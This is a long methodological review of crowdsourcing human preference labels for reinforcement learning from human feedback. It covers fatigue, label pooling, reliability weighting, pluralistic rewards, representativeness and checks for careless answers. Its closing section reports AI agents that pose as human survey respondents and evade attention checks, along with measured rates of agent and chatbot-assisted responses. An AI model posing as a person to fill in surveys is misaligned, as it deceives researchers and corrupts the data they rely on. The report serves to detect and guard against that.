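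Fatigue is easier to see in a study of text labelling, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026). Three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At the start, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches, the average had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9. Runs of five or more identical labels also became more common, mainly for two of the three people and in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. Three annotators are too few to establish how long people can usually label before they tire.

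People can work for much longer when they are comfortable with the task and earn an hourly wage. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes image labelling by students paid by the hour. After a short pilot, the median active time per person ranged from 73 to 118 minutes in the group sessions, and one student who worked remotely at a time they chose continued for 125 minutes. Students skipped fewer than 1% of the items in every session except one, which began with repeated server restarts. A remote session with game elements lasted longer than one without them (118 minutes against 95) at a similar pace, but students in the longer session also had more time available.

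An anonymous visitor to a web page has less reason to stay. Nobody seems to have measured when people abandon a survey of agent videos, and Bewley and Lecue's dataset includes only people who finished. Organisers can measure drop-out by saving each answer as it arrives. They should also vary the order of the tasks between participants, so that the same task doesn't always come last and lose the most labels.

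### Comparing groups of clips

Another way to get more labels from the same working time is to let people compare groups of clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that arranges an agent's behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The user selects two groups, removes any clips that don't fit, and decides which group is closer to the desired behaviour. The program suggests groups of similar size when its reward models' predictions differ on how the groups compare but agree on the clips within each group.

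One decision between two groups of clips produces several preference labels. If the groups contain five and eight clips, the program creates eight pairs, which is enough to include every clip at least once. Using all 40 possible pairs often left agents stuck with mediocre behaviour.

Kompatscher and colleagues tested the interface with ten people who had at least a year of experience in reinforcement learning. Each person trained Hopper twice, once with ordinary pairs and once with groups, and spent 21 minutes giving feedback each time.

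| Measure | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in 21 minutes | baseline | 86.7% more |
| Labels that contradicted the ground-truth reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average ground-truth return of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |
| Participants whose agent did better with this method | 3 | 7 |

The difference in return was not statistically significant. If the two methods were equally good, groups would still win at least seven times out of ten in 17% of such studies. The extra labels are also less informative than the same number of independent judgements, because eight labels can come from one decision.

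In simulations of six tasks, groups chosen by the program produced about three times as many labels as pairs (1,209 against 400). But when Kompatscher and colleagues limited both methods to the same number of labels, groups did significantly worse. A simulated user who picked groups freely did better than one who judged pairs, but the difference was not significant with equal numbers of labels. The user who picked groups also chose them by their true returns, which a real person can't see.

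The groupwise interface takes time to learn. Participants had 30 minutes of training on the two methods, and they found groups harder to use than pairs. The additional labels from 21 minutes of groupwise comparison would take about 18 minutes to collect with ordinary comparisons, so more than 18 minutes of extra training would outweigh the gain. In a ten-minute survey, the limit on extra training would be about nine minutes. Groupwise comparison therefore suits a few trained people in long sessions better than many volunteers in short ones.

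### Many people or many labels each?

Suppose a survey needs about 620 labels for one task. Each label takes 12 seconds, each participant needs five minutes for everything else, and the organisers pay $12 an hour plus a 25% fee. They could recruit 62 people, as Bewley and Lecue did, or ten people who each give more labels. The table also includes a middle option of 28 people, who give 616 labels in total.

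| | 62 people, 10 pairs each | 28 people, 22 pairs each | 10 people, 62 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per person | 7 min | 9.4 min | 17.4 min |
| Total time | 7.2 h | 4.4 h | 2.9 h |
| Total cost | $109 | $66 | $44 |
| Cost per label | 17.5 cents | 10.7 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Share of labels from each person | 1.6% | 3.6% | 10% |

With 62 people, more than two thirds of the $109 pays for instructions and other preparation. Every label also comes from someone who has seen at most ten pairs and may still be learning what to look for. For the same amount, ten people could each work for 43 minutes and provide about 1,920 labels in total.

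Those extra labels would still represent only ten people's tastes. Survey statisticians account for this with the *design effect*. If each person gives $m$ answers, and the deviations of two answers by the same person from the general view have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ answers are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, the 620 labels are worth 428 independent labels if they come from 62 people, but only 153 if they come from ten. Even 1,920 labels from ten people would be worth only 182, and no amount of further work by those ten could raise the figure above 200.

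For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of pairs per person is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{F}{s}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With $F$ = 300 seconds, $s$ = 12 seconds and a correlation of 0.05, the formula gives 22 pairs per participant. It gives 50 if people mostly agree and the correlation is only 0.01, and ten if tastes differ widely and the correlation is 0.2. Shorter instructions also make it better to recruit more people and give each of them fewer pairs. The formula is meant for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide for fitting a reward model, and it ignores practice and fatigue.

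The calculation also assumes that the organisers want one reward for everybody. Fitting a separate reward to each person takes many more labels per person. Kharyal and colleagues used 100 ratings from each participant for each task to do this. Ten labels per person are far too few unless the reward depends on just a few known features, as in the drink-serving study by Wilde and colleagues.

At the other extreme, in Bewley and Lecue's live experiments, one author provided 600 labels in each of four training runs, almost as many as all 62 survey participants together. Using a single labeller avoids repeated instructions and disagreements between people, but the reward then reflects the judgement of one person, who also knew how the algorithm worked.

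The 62 participants could also have been split between the four tasks. If 15 or 16 people had each labelled 40 pairs from one task, they would have provided the same 620 labels per task. Each person would have had only one task to understand and more time to get used to it. But each task's reward would have depended on a quarter as many people, and nobody could have ranked all four tasks by difficulty. For a survey with only one task, about 20 pairs per person is a reasonable starting point. At 12 seconds per pair, that keeps the whole session under ten minutes.

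## How do participants differ, and how should their answers be combined?

Two people who watch the same pair of clips can disagree because one is better at noticing what happened, such as a wheel brushing an obstacle. One may also know more about the task, such as how slowly a spacecraft must be moving when it touches down. Sometimes they agree about the clips but use the scale differently, so one answers 3 where the other answers 0. They may also want different things. For example, one may like a fast car and the other a cautious one.

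Organisers can treat differences in skill, knowledge and scale use as errors, because a clearer view, better instructions or a common scale would make the answers more alike. Such fixes would not reconcile two participants with different aims. If organisers use a method that treats one of them as mistaken, they are in effect choosing the other's aim.

Averaging over many people cancels out individual slips, since one person's are mostly unrelated to another's, but it doesn't remove mistakes that many people make because they lack the same knowledge. For example, most of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed had not considered the robot arm's power use, and another hundred participants would probably have overlooked it too.

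Showing participants the same pair twice helps to separate slips from lasting differences between people. Two participants with the same aims and knowledge should agree with each other about as often as one participant repeats their own earlier answer. Suppose people repeat their own choice 90% of the time but agree with each other only 60% of the time. If slips are random, two people's settled preferences differ on about three pairs in eight. Participants may remember their first answer and repeat it, so organisers should place the repeats far apart.

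### What the survey found about expertise

Bewley and Lecue published a comparison of participants by expertise only for Pendulum. Ratings generally agreed with the hidden reward at every level of expertise, and ratings from participants who knew reinforcement learning appeared to vary somewhat less.

This is weak evidence that experts judge better. Bewley and Lecue called the smaller spread only an indication, and Pendulum gives people little to disagree about, since the rod is either upright or not. Experts may also have used the scale more uniformly, or recognised a standard benchmark and guessed how its reward works. The result suggests that organisers need not exclude beginners from a simple task, but it is little evidence about a task like driving, where people's aims differ more.

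### When pooling rules disagree

Suppose 100 people rate the same pair on the scale from 0 to 10. Sixty answer 4, a slight preference for the left clip, and forty answer 10, the strongest preference for the right.

| Rule | Result | Favoured clip |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60 to 40 | Left |
| Median rating | 4 | Left |
| Mean rating | 6.4 | Right |
| Mean preference probability, with a noise floor of 0.1 | 0.39 for the left clip | Right |

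A majority vote gives everyone equal influence, while a mean gives more influence to people with stronger answers. Which is better depends on why the forty answered 10. The strength of their answers is useful information if they noticed that the left car almost hit a pedestrian, but not if they habitually answer 0 or 10 to every question.

Fitting a reward model to all the answers also pools them, though organisers may not realise it. With a cross-entropy loss, the fit depends on the mean preference probability for each pair, so it would favour the right clip here.

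### Majority votes, rescaling and reliability

For a majority vote, organisers show each pair to several people and store the most common choice as the label. If seven people are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 93% of the time. Bewley and Lecue's survey had no repeated pairs, so a majority vote would have just returned one person's answer for each pair.

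*Per-person rescaling* corrects for differences in how people use the scale. The program subtracts 5 from each rating and divides the result by the participant's typical distance from 5. In the example, suppose the sixty people who answered 4 usually answer within one point of the middle, while the forty usually choose the ends. Their rescaled answers are −1 and +1, so the mean is −0.2 and the left clip wins. If the sixty instead typically answer four points from the middle on other pairs, their 4 expresses a weak preference and becomes −0.25, so the mean is +0.25 and the right clip wins.

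Rescaling needs an identifier for each participant but no repeated pairs. With ten ratings, the estimate of someone's typical distance from 5 has a standard error of about 22%, assuming the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution. Using all 40 ratings from the four tasks reduces this to 11% and makes it less likely that someone appears to avoid the ends of the scale because they happened to get similar clips. Subtracting each person's own average instead of 5 is riskier, because if ratings have a standard deviation of 3, the average of ten has a standard error of almost one point.

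Another approach adds a reliability parameter $\beta_k$ for each person $k$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_k(i \succ j)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta_k(G_i-G_j)\right)}$$

When two returns differ by 1, a person with $\beta_k = 2$ chooses the better trajectory 88% of the time, and one with $\beta_k = 0.5$ chooses it 62% of the time. A person with $\beta_k = 0$ answers at random. The program starts with $\beta_k = 1$ for everyone and fits the returns. It then finds the $\beta_k$ that best explains each person's answers, refits the returns, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. It also has to keep the average $\beta_k$ at 1, because doubling all the returns and halving every $\beta_k$ would give the same predictions.

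This method doesn't need repeated pairs if the comparisons connect the trajectories well, because it compares each person's answers with what everyone else's answers imply. But ten answers give only a rough estimate for one person. If someone agrees with the fitted returns on eight of ten pairs, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. With 32 of 40, the range narrows to 65% to 90%. Programs therefore usually pull each estimate towards the group average, most strongly for people with few answers.

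A low $\beta_k$ doesn't show why someone disagrees. If 50 participants like fast cars and 12 like cautious ones, the program may treat the 12 as unreliable and give their answers almost no weight. If $\beta_k$ can be negative, the program may even reverse their answers. When the labels are graded ratings, a low value can also mean that someone avoids the ends of the scale.

### The spectral method

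*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates reliability from how participants agree with each other. It uses the Spectral Meta-Learner, a 2014 method for combining classifiers when the right answers are unknown. Every participant judges the same pairs, and the program stores each choice as +1 or −1. It then builds a covariance matrix, which records how strongly each two participants' answers vary together. The matrix's leading eigenvector, the direction in which the answers vary most, gives each participant a weight. The label for a pair is the sign of the weighted sum of the answers.

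The method works because people with independent errors agree more often than chance only to the extent that they are both right. If persons $i$ and $j$ are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, and each side of the screen shows the better clip half the time, the average product of their answers is

$$(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

If three people are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, the average products are 0.32 for the first and second person, 0.16 for the first and third, and 0.08 for the second and third. An organiser who knows only these products can calculate $\sqrt{0.32\times0.16/0.08}=0.8$ for the first person, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. Similar calculations give 0.4 for the second person and 0.2 for the third. Using these three values as weights lets the most accurate person outvote the other two together, which a majority vote would not allow.

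Chhan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated crowds. Each simulated person had their own level of consistency, a slight tendency to give more weight to the end of a clip, and up to a 20% chance of an accidental mistake. Most were wrong on 15% to 40% of pairs, which is close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in real people.

They generated 100 crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 people) for a task in which a simulated robot learns to walk. The spectral labels were more accurate than majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points. The advantage was larger when people's error rates varied more, because a majority vote weights everyone equally. In nearly all crowds, the spectral labels also had fewer errors than the best individual.

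To see whether this improved the agents, Chhan and colleagues chose a crowd of 15 for which the spectral method was about four points more accurate than majority voting. Agents trained on the spectral method's labels did better than those trained on majority votes in all three locomotion tasks, and in two they came close to agents trained on perfect labels. With another crowd, chosen because the two methods were about equally accurate, the difference between the agents was generally smaller. Chhan and colleagues averaged only six of the ten training runs, leaving out the best two and worst two. The results show that the method can help when some judges are much worse than others, but not how often real crowds are like that.

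The weights can also reveal a minority with different aims. In another simulation, 11 people wanted a one-legged robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 steps of training, the robot's behaviour involved a trade-off between the two, and the weights separated the groups. After 100,000 steps it did both well, so the groups agreed on which clips were better and the weights no longer separated the groups. A survey can therefore detect different aims only if its clips make people choose between them.

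Chhan and colleagues then simulated 150 people, 110 of whom wanted running and 40 jumping. A standard clustering method found the two groups from the weights alone. When the program combined the answers within each group, about 1% of the minority's labels were wrong, and none of the majority's were.

This method requires everyone to label every pair. If all 62 participants in Bewley and Lecue's survey had rated the same ten pairs, the organisers could have compared their answers, but the survey would have covered at most 20 trajectories per task. A possible compromise is to give everyone five common pairs and five of their own. The five common pairs would reveal broad disagreement in the group, but they are far too few to measure any one person's reliability.

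### Why one reward can match nobody

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. A participant's identity is hidden context whenever organisers pool the data without it. They proved that with unlimited answers and every pair equally likely to be compared, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks the options by *Borda count*, which is an option's average chance of winning against the other options.

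Combining participants' answers can produce a ranking that none of them holds. Suppose a survey shows a fast car, a brisk car and a slow car. Sixty people prefer them in that order, while forty put brisk first, slow second and fast last. Everyone answers according to their own ranking.

| Car | Share preferring it to the other two | Average | Fitted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 40% over fast, 100% over slow | 70% | 1.5 |
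| Fast | 60% over brisk, 60% over slow | 60% | 1.2 |
| Slow | 0% over brisk, 40% over fast | 20% | 0 |

The fitted reward ranks brisk first, fast second and slow last, although none of the 100 people has that ranking. It also implies that 42% of choices would favour the fast car over the brisk one, when 60% did. More answers would not change this, because the Bradley–Terry model assigns each car a single return.

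The result also depends on which clips the organisers include. Without the slow car, the fast one would win by 60 to 40. Including the slow car changes the winner because everybody prefers the brisk car to it, which raises the brisk car's average. Adding many clips of one kind of bad behaviour can therefore help whichever good behaviour the most people prefer to it.

Here the compromise may be acceptable, because the brisk car is nobody's last choice. But if half the participants want the fastest car and half want the slowest, their labels cancel out and the fitted reward does not depend on speed.

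Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people can have an incentive to answer dishonestly. In the earlier example, sixty people answered 4 and lost because the mean was 6.4. If they had known the organisers would average the ratings, they could have answered 0, brought the mean down to 4 and won. Volunteers who rate a simulated pendulum have little reason to do this, but people whose own wheelchair or car will use the reward might.

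Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset that combined judgements of how helpful and how harmless chatbot responses were. The dataset did not record which criterion each answer followed, but the model detected the conflict between them. In a driving survey, it might give the fast car a wide range of scores, which would show the organisers that an average hides a disagreement.

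However, a wide range doesn't show who disagrees with whom. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that the method averages over people separately for each state, so it can't take into account which answers came from the same person. It could find that opinions vary on both fast cars and late braking, but not that the same people like both. Finding that out requires linking each participant's answers, which organisers can do with a random code, without storing names.

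### Rewards for groups and individuals

Organisers can also fit several rewards. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides people into a few groups and gives each group its own reward. A neural network first learns to describe the robot's behaviour by predicting how each action changes the state. It trains on everyone's clips without labels, so labelling mistakes can't affect it. The program then alternates between fitting each group's reward and moving each person to the group whose reward best explains their answers. Answers from people outside a group keep 5% of their weight when the program fits that group's reward, so a small group's reward doesn't depend on just a handful of labels.

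Kim and colleagues used thirty scripted users, each with their own priorities for qualities such as stability and energy use. Each user marked separate random clips of a simulated robot as good or bad, so they did not all have to judge the same ones. Kim and colleagues then compared rewards for groups of users with one pooled reward and with a separate reward for each user.

In Hopper, when each user gave 10 to 50 labels, group rewards served users much better overall than a pooled reward or separate rewards. With 500 labels each, separate rewards gave the highest average satisfaction. But for the least satisfied 30% of users, the pooled reward did as well as any method, or nearly so, when there were few labels. Its results for them fell sharply once each user gave 100 labels or more.

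*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes each person as a mixture of the main ways in which preferences vary. Its method, P3L, turns each trajectory into a list of numbers and, for each answer, subtracts the rejected trajectory's numbers from the preferred one's. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to these differences to produce a small set of preference directions. When a new person answers some questions, P3L gives the most weight to the directions that best predict those answers.

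One version of P3L uses the participants' identities when it learns to describe trajectories, and another works without them. Kalra and colleagues compared these two versions with a single pooled reward and with *variational preference learning*, a 2024 method that infers a hidden variable for each person. Every user in the tests cared about only one aim, such as speed in the highway task or moving the kettle in the kitchen task. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a user's new answers.

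| Task | Aims | Pooled reward | Variational preference learning | P3L without identities | P3L with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 3 | 70.2% | 66.7% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 4 | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid robot | 5 | 76.3% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen robot | 4 | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

Using participants' identities affected the kitchen robot's behaviour much more than it affected the predictions. With four possible aims, the robot did what the user wanted 66% of the time when P3L used identities, but only 5% of the time when it did not. The robot never succeeded with the pooled reward, and succeeded 10% of the time with variational preference learning. P3L can work with anonymous data, but organisers have good reason to link each person's answers.

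P3L could also adapt to users whose aim was missing from the training data. After 30 questions, the version without identities predicted 94% of such users' answers in the reaching task and 78% in the highway task. A survey could use this approach to learn the main directions from many people and later ask each robot owner a few questions.

With enough labels, researchers can learn a separate reward for each person. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) did this for Hopper and Reacher, using ratings of single clips that Kharyal and colleagues had collected from six or seven people per task. They paired every clip with the others that the same person had rated, which produced an average of 5,700 pairs per person for Hopper and 9,900 for Reacher. These pairs contain far less information than the same number of independent comparisons, because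 they come from fewer than 160 ratings per person. Scoring single clips is still an efficient way to get a personal ranking, since each new rating adds a comparison with every earlier clip.

A personal reward needs fewer labels if it has few unknowns. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues learned an aggressive and a timid driving style from 118 labelled pairs. They fitted only the weights for overtaking and collisions and kept the rest of the reward fixed. The aggressive reward favoured overtaking and gave almost no weight to collisions, while the timid one gave no reward for overtaking and penalised collisions heavily. The researchers labelled the pairs themselves using measures such as the number of collisions, so this tested the fitting method more than people's tastes.

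An agent trained on an accurate reward for one person may still fail to satisfy that person. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) fitted a separate reward for each of up to 100 scripted users, who each had a preferred speed and sometimes a preferred energy use or height. Every reward predicted at least 90% of new answers correctly, but agents trained from scratch often never reached the higher speeds. Kim and Choi then trained agents for hard-to-satisfy users by starting from agents already trained to satisfy other users. With 100 users who had preferences about speed alone, this raised average satisfaction in one task from 0.35 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences between people can therefore help training if the organisers keep a separate reward for each person.

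### Are ten labels per person enough?

Ten labels per person are enough to help learn a shared reward, but not to learn much about an individual. The table shows what each method needs from a survey. Its last column is a judgement based on the calculations and simulations above, since nobody seems to have tested these methods on a real survey with ten labels per person.

| Method | Same pairs for several people? | Participant identifiers? | Are ten labels each enough? |
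|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Yes | No | Yes, with several people per pair |
| Per-person rescaling | No | Yes | Roughly; 40 is better |
| Reliability parameter | Helpful | Yes | Only if estimates are pulled towards the average |
| Spectral method | Yes, everyone judges every pair | Yes | Unlikely; the minority test used 100 pairs |
| Group rewards | No | Yes | Possibly, for a few groups |
| P3L | No | Helpful | Uncertain; new users answered 30 questions |
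| Separate reward for each person | No | Yes | No, unless only a few weights are unknown |

Group rewards look like the most promising choice for a survey of this size. Kim and colleagues' smallest test had 30 scripted users who gave ten labels each, 300 in total, and Bewley and Lecue collected 620 per task. However, the scripted users marked single clips as good or bad, so a version for pairs would need a different formula for the probability of each answer.

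The choice of which ten pairs a person sees also affects how well the program can identify their group. Suppose there are two groups, and on pairs where their aims conflict, people answer in line with their own group 80% of the time. With one such pair, the program can assign someone to the right group 80% of the time. Three pairs raise this to 90%, and ten to 98%. If most pairs compare a crash with a smooth drive, both groups will give the same answers and the program can't tell the groups apart. Organisers who suspect that aims differ should give everyone at least three pairs that involve a clear trade-off.

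Personalised methods can use a lot of data from each user. Chhan and colleagues note that variational preference learning relied on 7,500 preference pairs per user, which would take 25 hours at 12 seconds per pair.

### Whose preferences does the result represent?

Bewley and Lecue recruited participants through research groups and personal contacts. This is a reasonable way to test a method, but the answers represent only the people those contacts could reach. A paid platform reaches different people, but only those who sign up for such work and accept the pay. Kim and colleagues cite a warning about the "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a small group of annotators decides how a system behaves for everyone else.

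The effect on people outside the majority can be severe. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. Most customers benefit slightly, but poorer students lose advice they need to afford college. Similarly, a home robot trained on young engineers' preferences could move faster than older people find comfortable.

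Organisers who know the make-up of their intended users can weight the answers to match it, but this makes the results less precise. If 50 of the 62 participants are engineers but only 10% of the intended users are, each non-engineer's answers need about 37 times the weight of an engineer's. The weighted sample is then about as informative as 15 people chosen at random from the intended users. It is usually better to set quotas before recruiting, and to ask about characteristics that might affect preferences. For a driving survey, experience as a driver or pedestrian is probably more relevant than expertise in reinforcement learning.

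If everyone has to share one agent, someone must decide how to combine their preferences, even when the sample is perfectly representative. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates this decision from the learning step by learning each party's preferences before it selects a collective policy. Suppose one agent gives sixty people a satisfaction of 0.9 and forty people 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.5. The first agent has the higher average, 0.58 against 0.56. The second is far better for the forty people, and it has the higher geometric mean, 0.56 against 0.37, because that measure penalises very low values. The survey can supply the satisfaction figures, but the organisers have to choose the measure, preferably before they know which agent it favours.

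## How can careless, confused or automated answers be found?

A participant in an online survey works alone, and the organisers receive only the ratings. From a rating of 7, they can't tell whether the participant watched both clips, misread the scale or let a program answer. Inattentive people click more or less at random, while people who have misunderstood the task repeat the same mistake on every pair. Software can also click at random, or give sensible answers that aren't a person's preferences.

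Random answers do less harm than consistently wrong ones. If a share $c$ of $N$ labels is random and most pairs are close in quality, the data are about as informative as $N(1-c)^2$ careful labels. If the same share is reversed because people mixed up the ends of the scale, the number falls to $N(1-2c)^2$, since each reversed answer also cancels a correct one. With 620 labels, 10% random answers leave the equivalent of about 502 careful labels, and 10% reversed answers leave about 397.

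### Teaching and filtering a crowd

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) set up a pipeline in which about 100 paid crowdworkers labelled agent behaviour. The workers were aged 18 to 45 and came from many professions, but none had done research in reinforcement learning or robotics. They received a description of each task and criteria for judging it. For example, a walking robot was supposed to move right without wasting energy, but workers were told to prefer a robot that walked normally over one that slipped or walked on one leg, even if the second got further. Workers could rate two clips as equal, and they played each Atari game for at least ten minutes before judging clips from it.

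For every task, the researchers labelled five examples themselves and explained their reasoning in detail. During collection, they compared workers' answers with a small set of expert labels and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also checked labels as they came in and rewrote the task description where workers had gone wrong. In a survey, such rewriting belongs in a pilot, so that everyone in the main study reads the same text.

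To test the pipeline, experts labelled 300 trajectory segments from a simulated driving task in which a car turns left across traffic. Five crowdworkers then each labelled 100 trajectories under three conditions: with only the task description, with the five worked examples added, and with the filter added as well. Each addition significantly improved agreement with the experts, which reached 98% with both.

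The final figure is partly a product of the filter, because dropping labels that disagree with experts raises agreement with experts. Yuan and colleagues wanted this, since they aimed to align the crowd's judgement with the experts'. But a participant who understood the driving task perfectly and preferred a bolder turn would count as inaccurate. Organisers who want to know what participants prefer should therefore filter only on pairs whose answer doesn't depend on taste, such as a safe turn and a collision.

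A small validation set also makes it easy to misjudge individuals. Suppose it has ten pairs and passing requires eight correct answers. Someone who agrees with the experts 85% of the time in the long run would fail 18% of the time, while someone who clicks at random would pass 5% of the time.

### Comprehension questions

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues could check understanding more strictly because they had taught participants the delivery task's reward function. They admitted only US workers on Mechanical Turk with an approval rating of at least 99% and at least 100 completed tasks. After giving their preferences, participants answered seven questions, such as what happens when the van hits a sheep and whether driving into a roadblock can ever be a good choice. Each question was worth one point, with half a point for some partly correct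 answers.

Knox and colleagues excluded 58 of their 143 participants for scoring below 4.5 points. They then removed another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people, or 35% of the participants. Paying all 143 participants $5 each came to $14.30 per usable participant.

The sheep rule may have removed some careful participants, so the share of careless workers may be lower than two thirds. The delivery task has many rules, and one wrong click was enough to break the sheep rule. A careful participant who saw ten pairs with a sheep collision in one of the two clips, and slipped on 5% of answers, would have a 40% chance of slipping at least once. The rule removed 41% of the people who had passed the questions.

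The filter seems to have removed most random clicking. When Knox and colleagues added a constant chance of a random answer to their models, as Christiano and colleagues had done, the models predicted the remaining answers no better than before.

For a new task, organisers can ask participants factual questions, such as what the red strip means or which end of the scale favours the left clip. These questions work better before the rating starts, because a confused participant can then reread the instructions.

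### Pairs with an obvious answer

An obvious pair might show a spacecraft that lands beside one that crashes. If participants must choose one clip, someone clicking at random passes $k$ such pairs with probability $(1/2)^k$, or $(k+1)/2^k$ if the rule allows one mistake. On a scale from 0 to 10, only five of the 11 points favour the correct clip, so a random clicker passes five pairs in a row 1.9% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the forced choice.

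Careful people fail too. The table assumes that they answer each obvious pair correctly 97% of the time.

| Obvious pairs | Random clicker passes, no mistakes allowed | Careful person fails, no mistakes allowed | Random clicker passes, one mistake allowed | Careful person fails, one mistake allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 9% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 14% | 19% | 0.8% |
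| 7 | 0.8% | 19% | 6% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 26% | 1.1% | 3.5% |

Many studies use very few checks. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) gave each of 25 raters two obvious pairs, one of which compared a real clip with a frozen black screen, and nobody failed. One rater clicking at random could easily have passed both, but the chance that three such raters all did is below 2%. *Reward Lightning* used 5% of its pairs as checks, and *PlaylistEval* (2026), which deals with very long videos, used 10%. Both discarded all the data from anyone who failed. Raters for *PlaylistEval* passed all 40 checks. In a survey of 40 pairs, 5% would be two checks and 10% would be four.

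In pairs with an obvious answer, the better clip should sometimes be on the left and sometimes on the right, so that someone who always clicks left will get some wrong. If there are five such pairs, a participant who gets them all wrong has probably reversed the scale, since someone clicking at random would do so only about 3% of the time.

### Repeated pairs, response times and playback

Repeated pairs need no agreed answer, but they are much worse than obvious pairs at identifying individual unreliable respondents. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, users of the plain page gave the same answer to 79% of repeated pairs. If a survey repeated ten pairs and required at least seven matching answers, about 14% of people like these would fail and 17% of random clickers would pass. Ten repeats would also take twice as long as five obvious pairs. Repeats are more useful for measuring the consistency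 of the whole group. Surveys should swap the left and right videos the second time, because otherwise someone who always clicks left will look perfectly consistent.

*Subjective Quality Assessment of Compressed Tone-Mapped High Dynamic Range Videos* (2024) used several checks on people who scored videos one at a time online. Each session repeated six videos, and the researchers rejected the session if the two scores differed by more than 20 points for over half of those videos. Four "golden" videos of known quality tested whether people understood the task. The researchers also looked for people who gave every video the same score or barely moved the slider, as some do when a form won't let them continue until they move it.

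Response times can identify participants who answered too quickly to have watched the clips. *Sidewalk Moments* (2026) asked workers to watch two ten-second clips in full and excluded answers given in under 30 seconds. That limit would be far too strict for clips that play side by side, where a participant may need only two seconds to see that one spacecraft is upside down. A participant's median time over all pairs is a fairer measure than the time for any single answer. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling* required raters to view each video for at least five seconds before answering. This prevents very fast clicking, but it makes response times less informative, and raters can still look away while they wait.

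A web page can record whether a video loaded, played to the end or stalled. In the study of high dynamic range videos, any attempt to speed up playback ended the session. To check that people had paid attention, *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) asked 200 participants to name an object from the video they had just seen, and excluded only two. A survey about agent behaviour could ask a factual question after one or two pairs, such as whether either car touched an obstacle. Rather than build every check themselves, organisers can use the open-source software from Naderi and Cutler's *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (2022), which includes trap questions and checks of raters' hardware and network connections. Its results closely matched those of laboratory tests.

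### How common are automated answers?

Simple scripts that fill in surveys for money have existed for decades. AI agents, which combine a language model with software that operates a web browser, are harder to spot. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) describes building one that answered coherently and evaded the usual checks. Sensible answers therefore no longer prove that a person gave them.

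Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They detected AI agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% on every other platform. The detected answers looked more like the work of old scripts than of language models. However, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) points out that Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, which outside researchers can't examine.

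*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports higher figures, with between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failing its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers had verified in person. Some of the difference may come from inattentive people, who can fail such a test without using AI.

Participants can also ask a chatbot for help with part of a survey. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions and found assistance in about 1%, with no detectable rise over more than three years. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The figures cover only people willing to share their histories, so the true rate could be higher. The rate also depends on the task. *Recognising,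 Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that up to 45% of submissions to some of the team's own studies with open-ended questions showed clear signs of a language model.

Software probably produces no more than a few per cent of the answers on well-run platforms, but it may produce far more on the worst ones. People remain the larger problem. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in human data quality between types of platform mattered several times more than agents or chatbot help. Some apparent bots are also people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research in which Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and found real people who spoke little English. Simpler wording might help some of them,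 but it wouldn't help those who only want the payment.

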